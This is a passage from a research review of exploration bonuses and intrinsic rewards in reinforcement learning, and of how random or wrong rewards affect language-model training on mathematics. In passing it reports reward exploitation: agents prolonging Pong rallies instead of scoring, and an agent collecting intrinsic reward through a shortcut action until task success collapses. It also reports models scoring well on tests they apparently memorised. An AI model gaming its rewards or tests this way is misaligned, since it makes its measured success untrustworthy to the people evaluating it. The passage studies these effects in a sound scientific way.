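| Unlock a door | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Cross a large empty room | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

Object counts helped greatly when the task was to manipulate objects, but not when it was to cross an empty room. Much of ULEE's success on the first two tasks therefore came from a designer's choice of which changes count as goals. The program that generates goals and checks whether the agent has reached them also has access to the whole grid during pretraining, an advantage a robot in an unfamiliar building wouldn't have.

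### Keeping a world model and starting the policy again

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after each action, so an agent can train a policy on imagined experience. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic rewards in agents that were all built on DreamerV3, which learns a world model from the agent's experience. During pretraining, the intrinsic reward alone controlled exploration. The program also recorded task rewards, but used them only to train separate networks for evaluation, which did not affect the world model or the exploration.

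In one type of test, the agent had to perform the task using a policy trained entirely in the world model. On 25 simulated robot tasks where the agent could sense its joints directly, many intrinsic rewards led to the same performance as training on the task reward. In Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, the best method reached 51% of the performance achieved by training on the task reward. Many methods based on state entropy or skills beat random exploration on the robot tasks but not in Craftax.

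In a second type of test, Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the recorded experience but trained a new policy from scratch, which removes any benefit from practised behaviour. The best method in Craftax was Never Give Up, which multiplies RND's novelty bonus by a measure of how new a state is within the current episode. After 500,000 steps with the task reward, it scored 15.8, while an agent without pretraining scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8.

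That is a sixfold gain in sample efficiency only if the count excludes the five million steps of pretraining. With those included, the pretrained agent used 5.5 million steps, compared with the 3.1 million it would have needed from scratch. If every new task in Craftax brought the same saving of 2.6 million steps, the total saving would exceed the pretraining steps by the second task.

Simple intrinsic rewards often did as well as complicated ones. Over nine settings, rewarding prediction error in the world model's own features improved results by 17.7% on average, compared with 12.8% for ICM, which learns special features for the purpose. ICM had mostly done worse than no curiosity in the robot tests of Xiao and colleagues, where the agent kept training its pretrained policy. Curiosity may collect useful data but leave the policy with behaviours that don't suit the task. The two studies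 used different algorithms, though, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

Keller and colleagues varied how long the agent's policy trained in the frozen world model before the agent began collecting experience with the task reward. On a simulated walker, more training in the model helped throughout. In Craftax, 50,000 updates gave a better initial policy than 5,000, but the agent then improved less in the real game. With 500,000 updates, the initial policy was no better and later learning was much worse. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model is accurate for familiar situations but poor for those needed for further progress, so a policy trained in it for too long becomes committed to what the agent already knows.

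## Task information that enters through environments and data

Keller and colleagues did not give their agents the task reward during exploration, so their objectives pass the simple test for being task-free, which covers only the reward formula. But people also decide when an episode ends, what the environment contains, which experience to record and which settings to keep, and any of these decisions can give the agent information about the task.

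### When the episode ends

Suppose an agent receives +1 at every step, whatever it does. Every policy earns the same if episodes never end, but if death ends the episode, the agent earns more by living longer. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, surviving for 10 more steps is worth 9.6 and surviving for 500 is worth 99.3. With −1 at every step, shorter episodes earn more, so the agent learns to die as soon as it can.

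In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and loses a life by missing the ball. Staying alive therefore means breaking more bricks, so a reward of +1 per step is enough for an agent to reach a high score. Many novelty bonuses could also convey task information by rewarding survival, because visit-count bonuses and squared prediction errors are never negative.

This leaked information helps only if the task requires survival. In imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy demonstrations, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes agents that keep collecting a positive reward at each step without attempting the task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) adds that negative rewards push agents to end the episode, and that a bias toward either surviving or ending the episode can hinder learning.

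In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues stopped the ends of episodes from leaking task information by treating death as an ordinary step to the opening screen of the next game. Their agents still tended to avoid dying, but only because the opening was familiar and so gave them little curiosity reward.

Burda and colleagues' later RND experiments compared the two treatments directly in Montezuma's Revenge, without the task reward. Agents explored more rooms and scored higher when the bonus return continued past "game over". This suggests that RND's exploration there didn't depend on the end-of-episode signal, which if anything hindered it.

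### Curiosity in 54 environments

With the signal gone, Burda and colleagues could test what curiosity achieves by itself. Their 54 environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated-robot environments, two-player Pong and two versions of the nine-room maze. Outside the maze, the main experiments used the score only for evaluation. The agent's reward was the dynamics-error bonus, calculated on features of the screen:

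r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²,

where xₜ is the current screen, aₜ is the action, φ computes the features and f is the predictor.

The researchers wanted features that were stable during training, compact enough to predict, and sufficient, meaning that they kept the important information. They compared four kinds:

| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient | Result without task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
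| Raw pixels | Yes | No | Yes | Poor in every environment |
| Random network | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Beat random play in 70% of Atari games |
| Inverse dynamics | No | Yes | Maybe | Beat random play in 75% of Atari games |
| Variational autoencoder | No | Yes | Yes | No better than the two above, and somewhat unstable |

Inverse-dynamics features come from a network trained to predict which action led from one screen to another. A variational autoencoder learns to compress a screen and reconstruct it. In the paper, the agent was ahead of random play during most of training in 67% of games with random features and 71% with inverse-dynamics features. Inverse dynamics beat random features in only 55% of the games, so learning the features made little difference on Atari.

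Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained to maximize the score. In Breakout, each hit makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. Curiosity therefore rewards almost the same behaviour as the game does.

Curiosity does not always improve an agent's score. In Pong, the curious agent's games kept getting longer while its score levelled off, so it was prolonging rallies instead of winning points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, rallies eventually became so long that the emulator malfunctioned. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play.

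Researchers increased the number of Super Mario Bros. games running in parallel from 128 to 2,048. The agent then discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The researchers compared the runs by number of network updates, not amount of experience, so the result isn't evidence of greater sample efficiency.

The experiments also tested transfer in Mario. Agents trained on Level 1-1 and then continued on a new level, again with curiosity as the only reward. On Level 1-2, which has similar colours but different enemies and terrain, agents with either random or inverse-dynamics features did better than agents that started from scratch. On Level 1-3, where the colours change from day to night, inverse-dynamics features still helped, though less, and random features did not. Random features may depend heavily on superficial appearance, but two pairs of levels are too few to establish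 this.

### Where designers put the points

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works so well in games because designers use new sights and challenges to guide players towards success. Xu (2017) made a similar argument earlier in *Experience enrichment based task independent reward model*, noting that a player usually has to win the current level and enter the next to see something new. Xu also points out that the score on the screen changes as the player progresses, so the display offers a little novelty. Burda and colleagues turned the screens grey and shrank them, which would not have hidden the score.

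Mario's levels are an extreme case of task information entering through the environment. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) note in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* that the score is a reasonable measure of exploration in a linear game like Mario but may fail where many tasks are possible.

However, curiosity can help even without the designer's choices. Suppose an agent starts at the closed end of a corridor of 100 squares. In 99 steps, an agent that always moves to a new square visits every square, while an agent that picks a random direction at each step visits about 13. If an experimenter hides a reward in a square chosen at random, the first agent always finds it and the second finds it about 13% of the time. If a designer puts the reward at the far end, the second agent almost never finds it. If the starting square gives a reward on every return visit, the second agent collects more reward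 than the first.

So the curious agents' results could reflect wide coverage, helpful placement of rewards, or both. To separate these, an experimenter could move a game's points to randomly chosen events that players can reach with similar effort, without changing the game's images or dynamics. The score display would have to be hidden or updated to match the new points. If curious agents kept their whole lead over random play, the explanation based on reward placement would be wrong or at least unnecessary. If the lead shrank, the original placement must have contributed to it.

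Burda and colleagues did not run such a test. The failures in Atlantis and Ice Hockey are consistent with their explanation, but they acknowledge that an agent can also fail because it explores inefficiently. Without a measure of exploration independent of the score, almost any result in a particular game could fit the designer explanation.

### Correlations with scores and human play

Matusch and colleagues looked for the alignment directly by measuring agents' behavior and comparing the measurements with their scores. They tested the agents in Breakout, Seaquest, Montezuma's Revenge and a Minecraft task that rewards collecting wood. Two of the seven agents did not learn, one acting at random and the other doing nothing. The other five were PPO trained on the task reward, and RND and ICM each trained with and without it. Minecraft had only five agents because the researchers left out both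 versions of ICM, so the study's "26 agents" are 26 pairings of an agent with an environment.

To make screens countable, the researchers shrank each one to 8 × 8 pixels with four brightness levels. From more than two billion steps of play, they then calculated three intrinsic measures:

- Input entropy is higher when the agent's visits are spread more evenly over more screens.
- Information gain measures how much the agent's experience reveals about which screens can follow each action.
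- Empowerment is the information that the agent's actions carried about the next screen. This version uses the actions the agent actually took, not the best possible choice of actions.

They measured similarity to humans as the number of distinct screens that both the agent and human players reached, divided by the number that either reached. These are the correlations over all 26 pairings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

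| Measure | With human similarity | With task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |

All three intrinsic measures correlated more strongly with human similarity than with task reward. Their correlations with task reward also varied greatly by game, ranging from 0.48 to 0.91 in Breakout but from 0.00 to 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge.

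Even the weak correlations may overstate the link between entropy and task reward, because the agent that did nothing scored at or near the bottom on every measure. Calculated from the researchers' published values, the correlation is 0.28 in Seaquest and 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge. Without the inactive agent, both drop to about −0.1, while Breakout's is still 0.85. With six agents per game, these figures are very imprecise, but they give no sign that entropy tracks the score in the two harder games.

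In Montezuma's Revenge, RND without the task reward had the highest entropy of any agent. RND with the task reward had lower entropy but earned about 20 times as much reward per step. Entropy can distinguish active agents from inactive ones without showing which active agents play well.

The comparison with human players also has limits. By this measure, no agent shared more than 3.5% of its screens with them, partly because the human recordings were much shorter. Matusch and colleagues also note that they don't know what instructions the players received. If the players were trying to score points, comparing agents with them brings in information about the task.

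### Good policies from wrong rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, without trying anything new. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. Standard algorithms still learned good policies from many of the datasets, and sometimes did better than with the true rewards.

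One task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward as fast as possible without falling. Episodes in a dataset of mediocre play lasted 457 steps on average, out of a possible 1,000. A policy that imitated the recorded actions lasted 541. The offline algorithm ATAC lasted 808 steps with the true reward and at least 997 with each of the three wrong rewards.

An offline agent can't check what an unfamiliar action does, so most offline algorithms are pessimistic and assume that leaving the recorded data will turn out badly. Suppose every recorded reward is zero, γ = 0.99, and the agent assigns a value of −200 to leaving the data. A path that runs out of data after 10 steps is worth −200 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −181. One that runs out after 500 steps is worth about −1.3, and one that can continue forever is worth 0. Even if every recorded step had a reward of −1, continuing forever would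 be worth −100, compared with about −190 for leaving after 10 steps.

The robot's recordings stop when it falls, so the agent can stay within the data only by remaining upright. Longer episodes in this dataset also had almost proportionally higher scores. Pessimism therefore favours the better behaviour regardless of the reward labels. Imitation lacks this advantage because it also copies the actions that led to falls.

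Li and colleagues prove that a wrong reward will lead to a nearly optimal policy under three main conditions:

- The data cover every state and action that the best policy would visit.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough, and there are enough data.
- Any policy that stays within the data and does nearly as well as possible on the wrong reward is also within a small amount ε of the best return on the true task.

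Task information enters through the third condition, called positive data bias. This condition holds if all the recordings come from an optimal policy, since an agent can then stay within the data only by copying that policy. It can also hold when the recordings come from poor policies, if the worse episodes end sooner.

The failures support this explanation. Every recorded episode of the simulated cheetah lasts 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality. On most of the cheetah datasets, agents with wrong rewards did no better than the recorded behaviour or a policy that imitated it. They also generally did worse than agents with the true reward on datasets that mixed many policies, because there were many ways to stay within the data. More varied data can therefore hurt an agent with a wrong reward, even though it would help one with the correct reward.

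The experimenters also put some task knowledge into the datasets and training. When they used wrong rewards for robots that could fall, they removed the moments of falling from the data, since otherwise an agent could have stayed within the data by falling. In 15 robot-arm tasks, they ended each episode at the goal and marked success as a state in which the agent could remain forever. They say that without those marks, the data would generally have no positive bias. For nearly all the algorithms, they also used the true score to choose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and type of reward.

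None of this undermines the theorem, but it makes the experiments weaker evidence about datasets that nobody has prepared in this way. It also suggests a control for RaMP and proto-value networks, which both learned from recorded experience. Li and colleagues recommend training offline agents on wrong rewards as well as the true one, and estimating the bias of a dataset as

J* / (J* − J),

where J* is the best possible return and J is the lowest return from the three wrong rewards. If J* is 100, a worst result of 80 gives a bias of 5 and a worst result of 20 gives 1.25. A method that scores 85 on the first dataset has shown much less than one that scores 85 on the second.

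### Choosing settings and methods by their scores

Even when the data are clean, researchers usually choose the weight on an exploration bonus by trying several values and keeping the one with the best task score. Picking one of four settings conveys at most two bits of information, but the choice can determine whether the bonus helps or distracts the agent. In a test with no tuning, the curiosity bonus of Burda and colleagues improved the average score in four of five sparse-reward Atari games. In the fifth, Private Eye, the score fell from 5,020 to 3,037. The test used three seeds per game and the results varied widely, so it's weak evidence either way.

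Tuning on a single game can also make a method look better than it is. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) extended their earlier comparison of bonuses to 60 Atari games in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. They followed the usual practice of tuning on Montezuma's Revenge, where RND and two pseudo-count methods reached about 5,000 points and far outscored ε-greedy exploration. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores on a few and lowered them on others by a roughly equal amount, and they did not help more in games where exploration is hard.

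Taïga and colleagues then retuned two of the bonuses on five other games. This raised scores on those five, but the bonuses still had no general advantage over ε-greedy exploration. Increasing training from 200 million to one billion frames on the hard games didn't help either. Poor tuning therefore doesn't explain the disappointing results. Montezuma's Revenge looks like an unusually favourable case that researchers had come to treat as typical.

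*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) took selection by score much further, searching for a good intrinsic reward in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate combined rewards for four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something. Twelve numbers set the size of each event's reward and how quickly it recovered. The search evaluated 240 candidates by their success on two training tasks, using three random seeds per task.

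High scores in the search were partly luck, which is a general risk when picking the best of many noisy results. The best candidate from an adaptive search algorithm scored 0.707, but only 0.587 when Metoyer retested it with ten new seeds per task, and that algorithm's other two finalists also scored lower. The three finalists from a purely random search scored higher when retested, so the drop was not inevitable.

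The reward that Metoyer selected from the adaptive search did transfer to a new task, in which the agent must find a key to a locked room. It beat both the task reward alone and a standard novelty bonus, but agents trained with it solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs, compared with all 20 for an older, hand-designed reward. On this task, agents received the older reward for exploring, for picking up keys but no other objects, and for opening only the door that had been locked at the start. On one of the training tasks, where both rewards used general events, the selected reward did better. The hand-picked events therefore probably explain much of the older reward's advantage on the new task, although the older reward also differed in how it recovered over time.

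Selection by score did not protect against a problem absent during the search. Metoyer added an action that let the agent collect the intrinsic reward directly, without causing any of the events. On one of the training tasks, the average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below that of an agent with no intrinsic reward.

### New maps and random outcomes

An environment can stop an agent from memorising a solution without changing which events the designer rewards. A procedurally generated environment draws a new layout for each episode, so the agent cannot memorise a map. In a stochastic environment, the same action can have different results, which stops the agent from memorising a sequence of moves.

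Memorised moves do not explain RND's success in Montezuma's Revenge, because the emulator randomly repeated actions in the original experiments. Taïga and colleagues also used random repeats and saw a large gain with a different learning algorithm. But the map was the same in every game, and the keys that earned points also opened new rooms, so the gain could depend on where the designer placed the rewards.

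*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 adults and 26 children with agents trained for a million steps in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft that generates a new map for each episode. The people played for up to 20 minutes without being told the aim. Those with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, such as collecting materials and making tools. Information gain showed no such relationship, perhaps because a player can gain information by trying many actions that do nothing.

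The new maps rule out memorised locations as an explanation, but the measures still depend on the game's design. Lidayan and colleagues described a state by what the player was facing and carrying, and by any recent improvement in health or supplies. Making a new tool therefore both unlocks an achievement and creates a new state, which tends to raise entropy. Some of the correlation would follow from these definitions even if people were not seeking variety.

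Their agents with only intrinsic rewards did worse than adults on every exploration score, and worse on most scores than an agent rewarded for achievements and health. The agent trained to maximise entropy in its own learned features had lower entropy on the researchers' measure than the other agents.

The pretraining gains in Craftax, another game with generated maps, are stronger evidence that exploration can help, because Keller and colleagues compared agents with and without exploratory pretraining on the same task. The gains don't depend on a memorised map, but they may still depend on the game's rewards. Craftax rewards players for gathering materials and making tools, which an agent must also do to see more of the game.

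This objection doesn't undermine RLE's wide coverage of the four-room grid, because the researchers measured visits, not reward. Despite that coverage, RLE didn't find the reward more often than noisy weights did.

None of these objections applies to the guarantees for reward-free exploration, because the agent collects its own data and an adversary can choose the reward afterwards. The proofs by Jin and colleagues and later researchers therefore show that knowing the dynamics alone can prepare an agent for an unknown task, at least when the agent can count the states.

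## Random rewards in the training of language models

In 2025, researchers reported that rewarding one language model by coin flip improved its mathematics nearly as much as rewarding its correct answers. The guarantees for reward-free exploration can't explain this result, because they depend on learning the environment's dynamics, and a language model has almost no dynamics to learn. The state is the text so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word, to the end.

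### Grading answers in groups

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes a language model already pretrained on a huge amount of text and trains it on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes an answer, and the program gives a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward comes only at the end, so it doesn't indicate which steps of a long answer were good.

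A popular algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the program converts their rewards into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first and last are correct. The rewards are (1, 0, 0, 1), with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are (1, −1, −1, 1). Training then raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers it for every token in the other two. If all four answers earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the question has no effect.

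GRPO also limits how far each batch of answers can move the model, using a rule called clipping that it takes from PPO. The program usually makes several updates from the same batch. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the batch. The algorithm maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

where clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) means ρ kept between 0.8 and 1.2. In an answer with a positive advantage, a token stops contributing once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as before. In an answer with a negative advantage, it stops contributing once it is less than 0.8 times as likely.

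### What a coin flip leaves out

If a fair coin decides the rewards, the pattern (1, 0, 0, 1) is as likely as (0, 1, 1, 0), which gives the opposite advantages, (−1, 1, 1, −1). Every pattern has an equally likely opposite, so the expected advantage of every answer is zero, regardless of its content. This is also true of a biased coin, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero and every answer has the same chance of being rewarded.

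The correctness of most rewarded answers does not explain why random rewards work, because most of the penalised answers are then correct too. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, a fair coin rewards six of the correct ones on average and penalises the other six.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review a theory that puts the coin flip at the end of a scale of unreliable checkers. In this theory, the speed of learning is proportional to

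J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected).

A perfect checker has J = 1. A coin flip has J = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so under this theory the model should learn nothing on average. A checker that is wrong 40% of the time still has J = 0.2, and this weak signal can be enough. In one cited study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the errors. When they reversed the rewards on half the questions, the model didn't learn.

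This is very different from using random rewards to explore. The white noise that helped simulated robots was added to a real task reward. Here a coin flip replaces the task reward, so a model that happened to find a correct method would be no more likely to be rewarded for it. The coin flip also doesn't set a goal for the model to reach or measure novelty. The model can't benefit from recorded behaviour either, as offline agents with wrong rewards did, because in GRPO it writes its own answers. Any systematic gain must therefore come from what the pretrained model already does and how the optimiser changes it.

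### A large gain in one model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics. Each training step used 64 questions, with 16 answers to each. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, where it scored 49.4% before training. These were its gains after 300 steps with different rewards:

| What earns a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
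|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| Matching the model's most common answer, only on questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A fair coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

The probability of a reward mainly affected how quickly the model improved. Rewarding a random 70%, 50%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points. At 0.1%, about 98% of the groups contained no reward, so only about one question per step affected the model. When no answer earned a reward, accuracy didn't change.

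The same training rarely helped other models. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Every reward except the random coin flip clearly improved the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. We would expect such differences if the benefit comes from pretraining.

The gain also depended on the test. The AIME is a difficult contest for school students, with 30 questions in the versions used here. On the 2024 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from correct ones. On the 2025 questions, which are newer than the model's training data, correct rewards did clearly better than all the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

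### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues looked for an existing behavior in Qwen2.5-Math-7B that training might strengthen. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500. It had no way to run the code, so it wrote out the output it predicted. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in ordinary language. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code gradually rose to as much as 95.6%.

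The increased use of code probably explains only part of the gain. If accuracy had stayed at 60.9% with code and 28.0% without, raising the share of code to 95.6% would have increased overall accuracy by 10 points, to about 59.5%. That is about half the observed gain. This calculation assumes that code works equally well on questions the model previously answered without it, which may not be true.

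Other experiments support a causal role for code. Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with a sentence saying it would use Python, and its accuracy rose by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points, since that model had no useful habit of answering with code. When Shao and colleagues also required rewarded answers to contain no Python, the reward for using the answer box stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reward for wrong answers still helped on MATH-500, so code can't be the only useful habit that training brings out. Avoiding repetition may be another, because rewarding answers without heavily repeated text also helped.

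Even if code improves accuracy, something must still make it more common, and in some runs that could be chance alone. Suppose the share of answers with code drifts up and down, with no average tendency, until it reaches 100% or 0%. Starting from 65%, it would end at 100% in 65% of runs and at 0% in the other 35%. If answers with and without code kept their original accuracies, the model would score 60.9% in the first case and 28.0% in the second. The average across runs would still be the original 49.4%, but nearly two-thirds of runs would show a gain of 11.5 points even though training had no systematic effect. A few successful runs are therefore weak evidence, and the average over many runs is much more informative.

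### Clipping and likely tokens

Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping gives the drift a direction. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.01 when the model wrote the batch. Once its probability passes 0.012, 1.2 times the original, further rewards no longer raise it. A token that started at 0.9 would have to pass 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never stops rewards from raising it.

Clipping changes the average effect of random rewards because it removes rewards and penalties at different points. While ρ, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, is between 0.8 and 1.2, both count and they cancel on average. Above 1.2 only penalties count, so the average update lowers the token's probability, and below 0.8 only rewards count, so the average update raises it. A rare token can be pushed either way, but a token that starts with probability 0.9 can only be pushed up, because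 its probability can't grow by 20%. Over many updates, this could strengthen whatever the model already tends to write, including Python.

To test the idea, the team disabled clipping in three ways. They either deleted it from the code or changed one of two batch sizes so that the program made only one update per batch. Clipping has no effect on a single update because the probabilities haven't changed yet. On average, accuracy rose consistently with normal clipping but didn't improve meaningfully under any of the three changes. The average probability of the model's tokens also rose with clipping and stayed roughly level without it.

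Changing the batch sizes in these tests also reduced the number of updates to an eighth, so less training may explain those models' results. Deleting clipping from the code kept the number of updates the same, but the results varied greatly, and some runs reached high accuracy. The team called the mechanism a conjecture in 2025, but the 2026 abstract of *Spurious Rewards* presents clipping as the explanation.

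In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same main settings and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. They calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

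That calculation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the unclipped part is random noise that averages zero. Accumulated noise grows with the square root of the number of updates, while a consistent push grows in proportion to the number of updates. A push one-seventeenth the size of the noise would match it after about 300 (17²) independent updates, and 300 training steps contain 2,400. We don't know whether the push from clipping is that large or that consistent. Runs without clipping also improved, which is a more serious problem for the explanation because clipping could not have caused that improvement.

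Chen and colleagues found that clipping affects the model's entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many different answers and low when it nearly always gives the same one. Under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in both cases, so becoming more predictable doesn't alone explain why the model gets better.

### Remembering the test

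A model might also score higher because it has already seen the questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first part of each test problem and asked them to continue it. One problem asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the first 40% of the text, which doesn't mention 2²⁴, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question exactly and then solved it, while Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

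The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem word for word from its first 60%:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems. It's hard to see how it could do this so often unless the problems were in its pretraining data. The results also fit Shao and colleagues' finding that random rewards helped on the 2024 AIME but did little on the 2025 one. This comparison is useful because the two exams have the same format and similar aims. But each has only 30 questions, and even correct rewards brought smaller gains on the 2025 exam, so memorization may not explain the whole difference.

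Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Each combines whole numbers up to 100, or their fractions, squares and cubes, in a calculation of up to 20 steps. The answers often have many decimal places, so a reward for exact answers would almost always be 0. The correct reward for an answer a, when the true answer is b, was therefore essentially

1 − ½ min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ min(|a − b|/|b|, 1).

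If the true answer is 100, for example, an answer of 99.5 earns about 0.75. The researchers trained the model on 700 problems and tested it on another 300, using calculations of five or ten steps.

Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, until its average score was higher than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. Small gains on five-step problems faded on ten-step ones. When the researchers reversed the correct reward, performance quickly collapsed.

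Wu and colleagues conclude that memory, not mathematical ability, explains the earlier gains. The experiment supports the role of memory but can't fully separate it from mathematical ability. Long decimal calculations are new to the model, but it is also less confident in its answers to them than in its answers to MATH-500 problems. A typical token in its ten-step answers has a probability of about 0.5. If training with random rewards only strengthens what a model already does confidently and well, it could fail on these calculations even if memory played no part on MATH-500. A stronger test would use new competition problems that are about as easy for the untrained model as those in MATH-500.

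Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorized answers by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on rewards for wrong answers, the correct answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to it, but the question and answer together became less predictable. In Llama, both became less predictable. The team interprets the Qwen result as a sign that the model takes a shortcut from the question to a stored answer.

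The researchers also copied internal activity from the trained model into the original one, a layer at a time, and checked whether the original then gave the trained model's correct answers. This worked well for layers 18 to 20, but success dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama showed no such pattern. The researchers could also raise or lower Qwen's performance on the tests it had apparently memorised by strengthening or weakening certain neurons in the layers they had identified.

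This is good evidence that the training changes a specific part of the model, but it is less clear that everything passing through that part is recalled from memory. The team classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That group could also include questions where the model just began to use a better method or format. On LiveMathBench, where the team found no sign of leakage, accuracy still rose slightly, and the same questions improved with correct, wrong and random rewards. They suggest the model had learned to present its solutions better.

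Qwen's memorization and its reasoning in code may have the same source. In the Interconnects post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, suggests that Qwen's developers may have trained the model on versions of the test questions with different numbers. Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in a problem but stopped using code when they reworded the story around it. Training on such variants could teach a method that works only on familiar wording. Lambert notes that nobody outside the company can confirm this without the training data.

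### How good the model already is

Chen and colleagues think the model's strength on the training questions matters more than memory. They trained a version of Llama that had already learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Random rewards without clipping raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the updates became extremely large and accuracy fell sharply. With clipping, the Llama model improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had in their experiments.

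So the effect isn't unique to Qwen. But this doesn't rule out memorization, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama model and the teacher model showed signs of exposure to MATH-500. They point out that the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have been exposed to the test, didn't improve in the same way, which suggests that exposure isn't enough by itself. Shao and colleagues did get gains from that model, though only after more than 100 steps.

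The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. When Chen and colleagues switched Qwen2.5-Math-7B to training on past AIME problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. The distilled Llama and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved steadily early in training on the same problems.

Their theory explains the wandering better than the gains. Suppose n of 16 answers to a question are correct. With a perfect checker, the total reward of the correct answers, measured relative to the group average, is n(16 − n)/16. This is 4 if eight answers are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Coin flips reduce this total to zero on average, so the expected loss is the whole amount. A model with 14 correct answers therefore loses less than one with eight, and its training is steadier, but only because it had less to learn from that question. Since the average signal is zero in both cases, the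 calculation gives no reason for accuracy to rise. The expected loss is also 1.75 when only two answers are correct, so its size alone can't distinguish strong models from weak ones.

There is better experimental evidence that the starting model matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Both trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, and the later, more accurate checkpoint gained more on average. Its larger gain therefore can't be explained by it having written better answers to train on. *Mirage or Method?* similarly identifies the key condition as whether the model can already solve the task when given several attempts. Neither result shows whether the model solves the task by reasoning or from memory.

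### A low starting score and an unusual optimiser

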